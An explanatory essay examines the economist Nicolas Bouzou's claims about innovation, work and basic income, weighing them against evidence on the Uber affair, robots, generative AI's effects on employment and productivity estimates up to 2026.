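# Nicolas Bouzou on AI, work and economic growth

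## Bouzou's career and his case for innovation

Nicolas Bouzou (born 26 August 1976 in Boulogne-Billancourt) is a French economist, essayist and broadcaster. He calls himself a liberal in the French sense, meaning he favours free enterprise, innovation and competition. He studied at Paris-Dauphine University and Sciences Po, and holds a master's degree in finance. In 2006 he founded Asterès, a consultancy that writes economic studies for paying clients. He also teaches on the law and management MBA at Panthéon-Assas University in Paris.

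He has been a regular voice in the French media since at least 2011, when he began a morning slot on the television channel Canal+. According to FCE France's *Nicolas Bouzou*, a biography from about 2013, he was also giving around a hundred talks a year. More recent profiles differ slightly on where he now appears. Kyiv Post's *Nicolas Bouzou* lists him as an editorial writer for the weekly L'Express, the radio station Europe 1 and the news channel LCI. *Nicolas Bouzou* from IEDM, a free-market think tank in Montreal where he is an associate researcher, lists L'Express, Radio Classique and a weekly slot on BFM TV. Both profiles name him as president of the Rencontres de l'Avenir, an annual festival of debates in Saint-Raphaël that began in 2018 and draws about 12,000 people and 60 speakers.

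In April 2023, Bouzou explained under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into Uber's lobbying how Asterès earns its money. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), the firm had seven employees and wrote about forty studies a year for about forty clients. He said the client makes the first approach in 99% of cases. The clients are companies and trade federations (the 2013 biography also mentions local authorities and governments). They may want a confidential answer to a strategic question, or material for communications or lobbying.

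Asterès is open about its lobbying work in the ethics charter printed in its *Indice urbain du partage 2016* (2017). The firm explains that companies often call on it ahead of budget debates, and that it may be paid to demonstrate the economic harm a measure would do to the client. Under the same charter, clients accept that Asterès cannot commit to a result before doing the study. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a client who orders a demonstration of harm has already chosen the direction of the result, though not the figures.

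Of Bouzou's twenty or so books, these bear most on technology and work:

- *On entend l'arbre tomber mais pas la forêt pousser* ("We hear the tree fall but not the forest grow"), 2013
- *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world"), 2016
- *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is the future of man"), 2017
- *La Comédie (in)humaine*, with the philosopher Julia de Funès, 2018
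- *Sagesse et folie du monde qui vient* ("Wisdom and folly of the world to come"), with the philosopher Luc Ferry, 2019
- *La civilisation de la peur* ("The civilisation of fear"), February 2024

### The argument of *L'innovation sauvera le monde*

The 2016 book's subtitle translates as "philosophy for a peaceful, sustainable and prosperous planet". Its argument, and much of what Bouzou has written since, relies on a few economic terms. Creative destruction is Joseph Schumpeter's term for growth in which new products and firms displace old ones, as when streaming services grew and video rental shops closed. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a baker whose new oven allows 120 loaves an hour instead of 100 is a fifth more productive. Technological unemployment is the job loss, temporary or lasting, that follows when machines take over paid tasks, as happened to telephone operators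 when exchanges became automatic. Generative AI is AI that produces text, code, images or other content on request, such as a chatbot that drafts a clerk's reply to a complaint. It reached the general public only in 2022, six years after the book.

The numbered premises below are a reconstruction of Bouzou's case from the title, the subtitle and his other statements. The numbering is not his own.

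1. Innovation raises labour productivity.
2. Higher productivity makes societies prosperous.
3. Prosperity helps to bring peace and a sustainable environment.

Bouzou's case that innovation raises productivity and prosperity rests mostly on history. The publisher's 2013 blurb for *On entend l'arbre tomber mais pas la forêt pousser* said that nanotechnology, biology, renewable energy and artificial intelligence would shake the world more than printing, the steam engine or electricity, and that what looked like a crisis was one society replacing another. It also said that organisations that failed to adapt would disappear. Mainstream economics offers good support for the general idea. In *The Power of Creative Destruction*, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel argue that disruptive innovation has lifted societies to unimagined prosperity over two hundred years. Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize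 in economics for work on creative destruction.

A gain for "societies" over two hundred years, though, is a long-run average. The historical record makes it likely that a productive technology will eventually make a country richer, but it is much less informative about how long a particular group of workers will wait for the gains, or whether they will see any.

Bouzou had a test case in January 2016, when Asterès published a study of Uber that the company had paid for. The study covered creative destruction as it applies to digital platforms, particularly private-hire cars, along with job prospects in the trade and proposals for regulation. In his 2023 account to the inquiry, there had been a good deal of creation and little destruction. He said the combined revenue of taxis and private-hire cars had grown considerably since the platforms arrived, and the number of taxis had, if anything,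 gone up.

This is fair evidence that the market expanded. Nicolas Louvet, who runs the mobility research firm 6t and testified alongside Bouzou, added that service to passengers had improved over time, with taxis getting better as private-hire cars got worse. But the number of taxis is a weak indicator, since French prefectures decide how many licences to issue. Rising revenue also doesn't establish the premise about productivity, because output per hour stays the same if twice as many drivers make twice as many trips.

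The question of who receives the gains is harder for Bouzou, and he answers it with regulation. By his account, the 2016 study recommended tighter rules on platforms to shrink the grey economy and an end to Uber's tax optimisation. It also recommended that Uber convert UberPop, whose drivers escaped social charges, into its ordinary service. Taxis would keep their monopoly on street hails and their use of bus lanes. In 2023 he told the inquiry that taxation and social charges had both moved in the right direction since then. He thought platforms and drivers should negotiate the remaining issues, but that French unions and employers' bodies were poorly equipped for this because they deal mainly with employees. When asked how he would improve the legal status under which many drivers work, he declined to answer, saying he was not a specialist.

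So Bouzou accepts that productivity makes societies prosperous only if the state taxes and regulates the new firms properly. That makes the book's title too strong, because innovation is then only part of the solution.

Members of the inquiry disagreed on whether the proviso held for Uber. In the final report, *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (Simonnet, 2023), the left-wing rapporteur Danielle Simonnet discussed Uber's effect on employment under the heading "no job creation" and described drivers as living extremely precarious lives. Benjamin Haddad, the inquiry's chair and a member of President Macron's party, attached a long dissent. He saw large potential for new jobs and said that a balance between innovation, consumers and the established taxi trade had been reached in 2017.

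The last premise is the weakest. France's greenhouse gas emissions have fallen since 1990 while its economy has grown, but world emissions have kept rising with world output, so growth is compatible with a cleaner environment but doesn't guarantee one. Economists closer to the research than Bouzou face the same difficulty. In *Le capitalisme va-t-il sauver le monde ?*, a review of the French edition of the Aghion book, Guellec (2021) objected that the power of creative destruction is limited by the complexity of microeconomic decisions. Firms innovate where they expect a profit, so they may develop polluting technologies unless pollution costs them money.

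Uber is an example, and the figures come from Bouzou's own firm, Asterès. In *L'impact socio-économique d'Uber* (2022), the second study that Uber commissioned, the economists Alice Bouleau and Charles-Antoine Schwerer estimated that Uber's French passengers took 64 million trips in 2019. Based on a passenger survey, they estimated that 29 million of those trips could have been made by public transport. They caution that real substitution may be lower, because the survey did not check whether a bus or train was available. Replacing a metro ride with a car journey is usually worse for the climate. Bouleau and Schwerer wrote that greener vehicles could put Uber at the forefront of the ecological transition in the future. In a heading on the same subject, Simonnet writes that the spread of such platforms feeds the climate crisis.

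Prosperous democracies rarely fight one another today. But in 1914 Europe's most industrialised countries were richer than ever and traded heavily with each other, and they still went to war, using the latest chemistry and engineering. I found no dated reply by Bouzou to these objections about peace and the environment.

### The Uber commission

The January 2016 study became controversial in July 2022, when an international consortium of journalists began publishing the Uber files, 124,000 internal company documents from 2013 to 2017. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of a former Uber executive's hearing, the inquiry heard that the files had revealed a plan by Uber to approach some 1,850 political "targets" in about thirty European countries. Uber had also reportedly relied on well-known economists to tell French politicians that its arrival was good for jobs, consumers and growth.

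Bouzou was one of these economists. Uber approached Asterès in 2015 and paid €10,000 before tax for the study, whose title translates as "Uber: an innovation in the service of growth". The contract allowed Asterès to present the work to parliamentarians and the press, and Bouzou presented it to members of parliament in Geneva. He told the inquiry that he was presenting research and "in no way" lobbying, and that French parliamentarians had not invited him.

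Bouzou's fee was small by the standards of the affair. Two French academic economists, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar, produced a study of Uber's drivers for €100,000. In the United States, Uber paid the economist Alan Krueger $100,000 for a paper that other scholars have cited 981 times, according to Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022). A prominent economist told Axios that a payment of that size "is not trivial and is relevant". ProMarket's *relationships with academics is at the center of the uber files revelations* (2022) describes another inducement, exclusive access to Uber's data, which can be worth more to an academic than a fee.

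In his defence before the inquiry, Bouzou pointed out that the study's preamble identified Asterès as a consultancy and stated that Uber France had requested and funded the work. He noted that the contract contained the charter's clause against promising results, and said he had broken off relations with clients who pressed him to change his conclusions. He called the charge that Uber had bought the findings "both false and absurd", citing the proposals on tax and social charges that went against the company's interests. He also said he had personally been very much in favour of opening the market.

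The most damaging testimony came from Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the files. He had told the inquiry that Uber carefully selected the data it gave to economists so that the results matched what it had commissioned. Bouzou replied that Asterès could not verify a client's figures, that a company would be suicidal to supply false ones, and that he used as little company data as possible. His reply addresses falsification, but MacGann had accused Uber of selecting data, and a selection of true figures can mislead without anyone risking exposure. How much this matters depends on how heavily the study relied on Uber's data. Bouzou recalled only a few figures, such as the number of drivers, but the study's preamble mentions data on the amount, frequency and location of rides.

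The client matters where readers have to take something on trust, which here means the data from Uber and the choice of what to leave out. Where the reasoning is sound and the data are public, readers can check both and disregard who paid, because a fee does not make an argument false.

Simonnet believed Uber had picked Bouzou because he already favoured its model and worked with several Parisian lobbying agencies. If so, the money need not have changed his mind, but his agreement tells a politician very little, because Uber would not have hired someone who disagreed. Even if every Asterès study were honest, the published ones would still lean towards the clients, because some of its forty studies a year are confidential and a company has no reason to publicise findings it dislikes.

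Bouzou's remedy is more studies from all sides, with their funding disclosed. He told the inquiry that this would enrich France's economic debate. The economist François Lévêque made the related point in *Uber Files* (2022), published in L'Express, where Bouzou has a column, that legislators need the information lobbies provide. Simonnet objected that Uber and the big taxi company G7 could afford studies while self-employed taxi drivers could not, and that many economists would prefer more money for public research. Her objection seems right as far as it goes, because disclosure lets readers discount a paid study but does not help groups that cannot afford to commission one.

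In the 2022 Uber study, Bouleau and Schwerer, who declared their total independence, credited Uber's ride service with about 25,000 full-time-equivalent jobs in the transport sector. Yet they estimated that passengers could have made 58 million of the 64 million trips some other way. They calculated that 5,590 jobs, nearly all in taxis, would have been lost if employment in taxis and public transport followed demand, but left this loss out of their total because public authorities control the supply of both. A reader who rejects that reasoning can subtract those jobs, which brings the total down by more than a fifth, to roughly 19,400.

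Bouleau and Schwerer chose not to discuss whether Uber drivers were really employees, because the courts and the European Commission were then considering the question. They assumed the drivers' existing status in all their calculations. If drivers became employees, Uber's costs, its fares and the number of people it could keep in work might all change, and the study gives no figure from which to estimate those changes.

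## Why Bouzou expects work to survive AI and rejects a basic income

In September 2017, Bouzou published *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme*, in which he attacks the end-of-work thesis, the claim that machines will permanently remove most of the need for human labour. According to the publisher's description, no unemployment anywhere in the world is due to new technology, and France's labour market and training system are solely to blame for its mass unemployment.

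*A full employment society is essential* (Jutzet, 2018), a review by the Swiss liberal writer Nicolas Jutzet, gives the reasoning in more detail. Jutzet reports arguments based on history, employment statistics and the abilities that people have and machines lack. He agrees with the book and mixes his own arguments with the book's, so some of the details below may be his.

### Tiberius, the Luddites and the canuts

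Bouzou argues that people have always feared the end of work, yet work has never ended. His oldest example is a story about the Roman emperor Tiberius, who reigned from 14 to 37 AD. A craftsman showed Tiberius a glass that did not break when thrown to the ground. When the man said nobody else knew the secret, Tiberius suppressed the invention. Bouzou also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and the canuts, the silk weavers of Lyon.

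None of these is a clean example. Even in Jutzet's telling, Tiberius worried that the glass would lower the value of gold, silver and bronze. Pliny the Elder, who recorded the story, doubted it. A better example is Suetonius's story that the emperor Vespasian declined to use a device for moving heavy columns because he had to feed his people. The canuts revolted in 1831 because merchants refused to honour a minimum price for their work. The Luddites were mostly defending their wages and trade, and they had reason to. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

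The general claim still holds, because better examples support it. In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted an economy with almost no workers, but employment in rich countries kept growing.

But a run of failed predictions is reassuring only if AI resembles earlier machines. Melchior, a French site for economics teachers, summarises the opposing case, which the economist Wassily Leontief made in 1983. Towns and farms relied on horses for millennia, until the combustion engine replaced them fairly quickly. Leontief expected computers and robots to do the same to people. The British economist Daniel Susskind also thinks there will not be enough work for everyone this century.

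Bouzou's argument from history depends on his claim that people will keep some abilities that machines lack. Past demand for horses would also have looked reassuring in 1900, before motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike people, however, horses could not retrain and had never done much besides pull and carry.

### World employment and the robot correlation

Jutzet repeats International Labour Office figures showing that world unemployment fell from 6.4% in 2000 to 5.8% in 2016 while the workforce grew from 2.8 to 3.4 billion. That works out at about 580 million more people in work. Unemployment has since fallen further, to about 5% in 2024.

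This refutes the claim that machines have already ended work. It is weaker evidence of technology's effect, because the world's population grew by more than a fifth between 2000 and 2016, and the workforce would have grown with it anyway. The unemployment rate also counts only people who are looking for a job, and in poor countries few people can afford to go without work.

French unemployment fell after the book came out, and by 2023 it was the lowest since 1982, according to Verdugo's *L'IA et l'emploi*. It was back up to 7.9% by the last quarter of 2025 (Crédit Agricole, 2026). We can't learn much about AI from either change without comparing workers who are more exposed to it with those who are less exposed.

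Bouzou claims in the book that unemployment is lowest in the countries with the most robots. This holds for the countries at the top of the International Federation of Robotics' 2016 ranking, but not consistently further down. South Korea had 631 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Singapore 488, Germany 309 and Japan 303, and all four had unemployment of around 4% or less. Spain had 160 and the United Kingdom 71, yet Spain's unemployment rate was about four times as high.

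Even a perfect correlation between robot use and low unemployment would not show that robots protect jobs. Firms buy robots when workers are scarce, as in ageing Japan and Germany, so low unemployment may be what leads them to automate. Good vocational training or strong export industries could also produce both low unemployment and heavy robot use. To isolate the effect of robots, a researcher needs places that received more of them for reasons unrelated to the local job market.

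Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tried to do this in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and estimated each one's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the speed at which the same industries in Europe had adopted robots. They used European adoption because it is unlikely to depend on local job markets in America. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The effect is modest but hard to reconcile with the publisher's "no unemployment anywhere".

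French evidence supports Bouzou more. Philippe Aghion and three co-authors followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2015 in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020). They estimated that 10% more automation raised employment by about 2.8%, and the effect was positive even for unskilled industrial workers. At the industry level, however, jobs grew only where firms faced international competition, which suggests that French firms were taking customers from foreign ones. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo similarly found that, within France, firms that adopted robots grew while their competitors shrank, and overall industry employment fell.

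A country can gain jobs by taking customers from its neighbours, but the world as a whole cannot. These studies support Bouzou's main thesis, since robots did not come close to ending work, but they undermine his use of the correlation. They may also be a poor guide to AI. The speaker in a 2023 discussion published by CEPR, a European network of economists, pointed out that robots replaced repetitive manual tasks such as bottling liquids, whereas AI can be used almost anywhere that people use their intelligence.

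### Which human advantages still hold in 2026

Jutzet argues that people should concentrate on work that needs social interaction, artistic creativity or good sensorimotor coordination, and that health and care jobs will become more central. The point about coordination comes from Moravec's paradox. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent.

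Creativity has held up worst. In 2018 Jutzet wrote that a machine has trouble thinking up a joke. Six years later, in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that people rated the chatbot's jokes as at least as funny as those of ordinary people, even though they tested an old version. Audiences may still prefer human novelists and comedians, but that preference protects a few well-known artists better than it protects advertising copywriters.

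Social skill no longer protects a job from AI when the contact is in writing. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 patients' questions from an online forum and asked health professionals to compare a doctor's answer with ChatGPT's. They preferred the chatbot's answer 79% of the time and rated it empathetic far more often. Jobs that need someone in the room are less exposed, because a chatbot cannot wash a patient and many parents will want a human teacher whatever the software can do.

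Recent evidence on physical work roughly matches what Moravec, Bouzou's source, would have predicted. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), drawing on Banque de France figures, reports that the more a job can be done remotely, the easier it is to automate. By this measure, a plumber's job is safer from automation than a paralegal's.

Jutzet's account leaves out another advantage, tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes it from codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. In the United States, employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.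 This is good for people who already have experience but a problem for everyone else, because people usually get experience by being hired as beginners.

Bouzou could appeal to comparative advantage. People do not have to beat machines at anything to find work. As long as computing power and robots are scarce, it is most profitable to use them where their lead over humans is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is probably the best theoretical argument against the end-of-work thesis, but it guarantees only that people will have some work, not that the wage will be enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts in 1930, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

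### When cheaper services keep people employed

AI can reduce the labour needed for each unit of a service without reducing employment, if customers buy enough additional units. Suppose an accountancy firm needs 10 hours to prepare a set of accounts, and AI reduces this to 7. Suppose the price also falls by 30%, which assumes that competition passes on the whole saving and that the firm's other costs fall by the same percentage. The work needed for 100 sets would fall from 1,000 hours to 700. To keep the firm's work at 1,000 hours, demand would have to rise to about 143 sets (1,000 ÷ 7), or about 43% more.

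Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is *e*, clients order 100 × 0.7^(−*e*) sets.

| Elasticity | Sets ordered | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 837 |
| 1 | 143 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 1,195 |

The break-even point is an elasticity of 1, where clients spend as much in total as before. Few companies would want 43% more sets of annual accounts, so accountancy is probably nearer the top row. Legal advice might be nearer the bottom row, because many people go without it at today's prices.

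In the top row, 163 hours of accountancy disappear, but clients also spend 16% less and can use the money for something else. If they spend it on services that need as much labour per euro, 163 hours of work appear in other sectors and total employment is unchanged. Displaced accountants may move to those sectors if they have the skills and live in the right place. Bouzou's optimism depends on such moves working reasonably well, which is presumably why he emphasises training reform so much.

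The 30% price cut may be an overestimate. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, in which firms expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If prices don't fall, customers have no reason to buy more. The saving goes to owners or to the remaining staff, and the effect on jobs depends on how they spend it.

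### Evidence on AI and jobs since 2022

The most detailed numbers come from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from January 2021 to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and splits them into five groups.

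Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so the data show no sign of the end of work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline finding is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

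The three economists avoid calling this the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it persists when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI seems likely to explain part of the gap.

France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). According to Le Monde Informatique's *Eric Boisson président du groupe Zol* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in the most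 exposed occupations fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026. Some of that fall may be due to France's weak job market, so the figure does not measure AI's effect.

Bergeaud and colleagues also found fewer contract terminations, and no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. So French companies seem to be keeping the staff they have and taking on fewer beginners. This is compatible with Bouzou's thesis, although people who have barely started work lose out, and unemployment figures may not count those who stay in education.

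An earlier French study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025) by Aghion, Simon Bunel and colleagues, found that employment and sales rose at firms after they adopted AI between 2018 and 2020, although using AI for administrative work had a small negative effect. The data predate ChatGPT, and growing firms may simply be more likely to adopt new tools. That could also explain why, in a euro-area survey from the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster job growth. French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years.

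DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt confident predictions from either side. Bouzou's forecast that work will survive AI has held through the first four years of generative AI, but the stronger claim that new technology causes no unemployment now looks doubtful.

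### Two objections to a basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work. A search found no direct statement by Bouzou on the idea. In his review, Jutzet himself attacks it as an easy way for politicians to accept the end of work without attempting hard reforms. The book does provide grounds for two objections, that work is not disappearing and that it has a value beyond pay.

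The best reply to the first is that the case for a basic income does not depend on the end of work. Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher who has promoted the idea since the 1980s, told The Progressive Post, in *Il faut restructurer la manière dont on distribue les revenus*, that he was far from convinced that jobs would disappear, yet he supported a basic income. People who change jobs, retrain or earn irregular pay could use a secure income even at full employment. Susskind, by contrast, expects work to shrink, as he explained to Zaizoune (2023), in *Nous devrons réfléchir sérieusement aux loisirs*, but he favours a conditional basic income, whose recipients would be asked to contribute to their community in other ways. So even if Bouzou is right about the future of work, he would still have to make most of his case against a basic income.

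The cost of a basic income would give Bouzou a stronger argument against it. A 2017 review in La Vie des idées of a book by Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght noted that the cost hurts the idea's image, as does the oddness of income without work. Paying €600 a month to France's 54 million or so adults would cost about €390 billion a year, around 13% of national output, before subtracting any benefits it replaced.

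The second objection is more fundamental. Bouzou ends the book by imagining workers who do not want to retire, in a world where "work keeps death at bay". There is good evidence that losing work hurts people in ways that the loss of income does not explain. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The unemployed had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and lost track of their days.

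But the villagers of Marienthal had no choice about being out of work, while recipients of a basic income would be free to work. If work is as valuable as Bouzou believes, most of them should keep working. Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested this in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour market participation by 2 percentage points.

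Both sides can use this result. The drop in work is small for such a large payment, which suggests that most people want or need to keep working. But recipients did work less, and they spent most of the freed time on leisure. A lifelong payment to everyone might also reduce work more than three years of payments to a few people, since people rarely give up a career for a temporary income.

In *Surfer plutôt que travailler ?* ("Surfing rather than working?"), Vanderborght defends an income with no duty to work against the charge that it rewards laziness. Van Parijs developed the liberal form of this defence, which holds that the state should not favour people who love their jobs over people who would rather surf. As a liberal, Bouzou would need to explain why his own love of work should shape public policy. He could reasonably answer that taxpayers should not have to fund the surfer, but that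 argument is about fairness rather than the value of work.

### *La Comédie (in)humaine* and bad jobs

The year after *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme*, Bouzou and Julia de Funès published a book about why so many people are unhappy at work. Pellerin writes in *The inhuman comedy* that the book starts from the idea that people generally like going to work but cannot bear the absurdity of management.

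Bouzou and de Funès borrow Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, which is mere production and close to mechanical, and *praxis*, which is action that changes the world and the person doing it. They think work is fulfilling when it is praxis, and that this requires employees to have a purpose they understand and enough autonomy to pursue it. In their view, companies undermine both with rigid procedures, constant monitoring and pointless meetings, then try to make up for it with table football and "chief happiness officers". Their remedies include more remote work, scrapping time clocks and halving the time spent in meetings. They also want firm leadership, as long as leaders trust their staff.

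Much of this will be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large office. It also narrows the objection to basic income, because if work is valuable for the purpose and autonomy it gives people, a job that offers neither has little value beyond its pay. The French psychiatrist Christophe Dejours, in an interview published by LCI Education, said that work can help people grow but can also cause suffering that ends in suicide. A warehouse worker whose scanner times every movement is doing poiesis by Bouzou's standard, and a basic income would make it easier to quit.

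Bouzou would naturally answer that firms should fix their management. But his remedies are voluntary, and a firm has little reason to adopt them if its staff cannot afford to leave. Defenders of a basic income argue that the power to refuse a bad job would force employers to improve it. There is little evidence for this so far. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, but their payments went to too few people to put pressure on employers, so the experiment could not show whether a universal payment would push employers to improve jobs.

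## Bouzou on generative AI, French growth and European regulation

Bouzou argues that innovation will bring prosperity, so his case depends on AI raising labour productivity as well as leaving people in work. A search found no dated statement by him since late 2022 on generative AI, its effect on French growth or the EU AI Act. His firm has published on AI, but its economists sign their own studies, so their findings are not evidence of his opinions.

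### Two hours a week for bakers and plumbers

In Asterès' *L'Intelligence Artificielle et les chefs d'entreprise artisanale* (2024), Elie Kruk and Charles-Antoine Schwerer estimated how much time generative AI saves owners of craft businesses, such as bakers, hairdressers and plumbers. FAFCEA commissioned the study. It pays for these owners' training, so it has a mild interest in findings that a new skill is worth learning.

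Kruk and Schwerer surveyed the fund's contacts in September 2024 and kept about 1,200 answers. The average owner worked 46 hours a week, 10 of them on quotes, invoices, customer messages and other administration. About 27% used AI at work. Those who did said it cut the time for a task by a third on average and already saved them 2.1 hours a week.

If non-users used AI as much as current users do, the average owner would save 1.7 hours a week, which Kruk and Schwerer count as a productivity gain of 4%. In their most optimistic scenario, where every owner also uses AI for tasks like photo editing and brainstorming, the saving is 4.3 hours, or 9%. Owners could take this as free time or turn it into €2.5 to €6.5 billion of extra output a year, roughly 0.1 to 0.2% of French GDP.

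Users reported these time savings themselves, and nobody measured them. The sample also over-represents the trades that use AI most. Manufacturing and service trades, where 30% of owners use it, make up 73% of respondents but 45% of craft businesses. Builders, of whom 16% use it, make up 21% of respondents but 48% of craft businesses. Asterès acknowledges that this raises the usage figure but chose not to correct for it. Weighting each trade by its actual share of craft businesses lowers the figure from 27% to about 23%.

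### From saved time to tax revenue

The time a plumber saves by finishing her invoices early doesn't by itself make France richer. For that, firms have to reorganise work to use that time, output per hour has to rise, and the extra income has to reach French households, companies and the tax office.

Economists have good evidence that AI saves time on single tasks. Asterès lists experiments in which AI made customer-support staff 14% more efficient and software developers 56% faster. But a firm may have few tasks that suit AI so well. In an early 2026 survey, the Banque de France (2026) found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 staff used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of users had seen a productivity gain so far, and 38% named a lack of uses as the main obstacle.

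Reorganising takes longer. If a clerk saves an hour a day and nobody gives him other work, the firm produces no more than before. Factories that bought electric motors in the 1890s gained little until managers redesigned the shop floor around them, which took decades. Computers filled offices in the 1980s with no visible effect on productivity statistics, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox, after Robert Solow. Frédéric Cherbonnier, in TSE's *AI* (2025), describes this paradox as the main source of pessimism about technology, but says AI seems to be proving the optimists right.

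A slower stage of the work may limit how much AI speeds up even a firm that reorganises. Suppose a software team needs 100 hours for each release, 36 for writing code and 64 for design, review and testing, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. The coding then takes 13 hours and the whole release 77, so the team can publish only 30% more releases.

Part of the income may also leave the country. In a study for Cigref, an association of large French organisations that buy IT, Asterès (2025) estimated that EU firms' purchases of cloud services and software bring the American economy €264 billion a year, or about 1.5% of the EU's GDP. The figure is rough because Asterès relied on interviews where data were missing. A French firm that rents an American model can still gain more than it pays, but the supplier's profits and most of the tax on them go abroad.

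### Why economists' estimates differ so widely

An extra percentage point of growth a year would leave output about 10.5% higher after ten years (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105), while an extra 0.07 points would leave it about 0.7% higher. In an economy of €3,000 billion, the gain would be €315 billion a year in the first case and €21 billion in the second. French taxes and social contributions take about 43% of GDP, so the state would collect roughly €135 billion or €9 billion more a year. The €135 billion would have covered most of France's 2024 budget deficit of about €170 billion.

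Economists have defended growth figures close to both. In *La productivité*, Bunel (2025) reports Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year. Bunel's work with Philippe Aghion gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68.

Both estimates use a formula from Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It multiplies three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with, the share of those tasks where using it will be profitable within ten years, and the average cost saving on them. The result is the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The top row below shows Acemoglu's values, and the other two show values invented for comparison.

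| Tasks AI could help with | Share where it pays | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 40% | 50% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% | 12% | 1.1% |

None of the values in the bottom row is absurd, yet together they multiply the result by about 17. Acemoglu's 23% looks the least reliable, because it comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system, whereas a chatbot subscription can cost €20 a month.

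AI has also improved a lot since 2024. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, told a parliamentary hearing recorded in Opecst's *Où va l'IA* (2026) that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. He added that coding agents had upended software development within a year. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more in the long run than cheaper office work. According to *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit*, more than 200 economists and researchers have signed a declaration that AI could transform the economy faster than the industrial revolution did.

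Acemoglu is cautious mainly because early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate fell below 0.55% for the whole decade.

The 2024 Asterès study misreports this figure as 0.55% *a year*. For Aghion and Bunel it gives 0.8 to 1.3% a year, their estimate by analogy with electricity and computing, and omits the lower median they obtained from the task formula. A reader would conclude that the sceptic and the optimists differ by a factor of about two, when the real gap is more than tenfold. The mistake doesn't affect the results for craft businesses, which come from the survey, but it makes a large effect on growth look much less controversial than it is.

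### Growth and productivity up to 2026

In the United States, the surge in demand for AI since late 2022 has mainly led businesses to invest faster in IT hardware, software and data centres, according to Insee's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026). Digital investment now adds more to growth there than in France. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it later helps anyone work faster, so this spending isn't evidence for the optimists' forecast.

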